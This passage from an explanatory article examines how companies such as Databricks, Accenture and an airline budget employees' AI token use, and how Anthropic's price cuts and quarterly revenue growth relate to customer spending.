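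Databricks, which sells data and AI software, doesn't limit its engineers' AI use. Nikita Shamgunov, who leads engineering there, acknowledged that some of them therefore still use as many tokens as they can. But Databricks has something to gain from enthusiasm for AI, and it also sells a tool that lets other companies monitor and cap their employees' AI use. Some managers told SemiAnalysis that bigger budgets would lead people to automate tasks they shouldn't, such as writing emails, a view SemiAnalysis called naive.

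As a compromise, some companies include tokens in each project's budget. Long describes a major American airline that does this. For a project expected to bring in $10 million, the finance department might approve $1 million in total spending and let the team choose how much of it to use on AI. Accenture funds projects in a similar way. Under both approaches, anyone who wants more tokens has to justify them against other uses of the same money, but both take more administration than a flat limit.

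If an engineer always spends up to the $1,500 cap, cutting the price per million tokens from $3 for input and $15 for output to $2 and $10 buys 50% more tokens but leaves the bill unchanged. The company saves money only on employees who stay below their cap.

### Spending since September

AI providers have responded to customers' complaints about cost. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July with an adjustable effort level, which Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) described in the context of growing concern about expensive AI bills. In September, Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75% on Fable 5.1, its most expensive generally available model. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the new price as $0.25 per million tokens, so the old one was $1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) said the cut should make long-running agents cheaper.

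Customers' total payments to Anthropic still rose. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion in the three months to the end of September, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic said that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about $6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, so they offset only about a tenth of the growth.

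Sonnet 5 probably accounts for part of the $600 million, because it costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6. The amount is unknown, since the total also covers other models and negotiated discounts. The August decision had no separate effect visible in these figures, because customers paid $2 and $10 throughout the quarter and the cancelled increase would have applied only in September.

Much of the growth came from existing customers. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid earlier, usually a year before. At 900%, a group that once paid $100,000 now pays $900,000. Customers outside the five largest provided 79% of revenue in the third quarter, so the growth wasn't confined to a few very large customers.

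An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* attributed the growth to more customers running more agents, with each agent completing more steps and each task using more tokens. The analyst also described the revenue as repeatable but not necessarily guaranteed by contract, so customers could cut their spending fairly quickly.

Some companies appear to have begun limiting their spending. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the dollar increase fell from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Even with the $600 million added back, the increase is smaller than the previous quarter's. Spending caps and cheaper rivals may both have contributed, but the quarterly totals don't show how much of the slowdown is due to each.

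*‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’* (Kelly, 2026) reported in October on a survey in which 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans this year because of token costs. The survey was carried out by Cloudera, a data software company that may benefit if companies worry about those costs. The organisations' bills may still have risen. A company that spent $2 million last year and cut this year's planned spending from $10 million to $6 million would be among the 89%, even though its spending had tripled.
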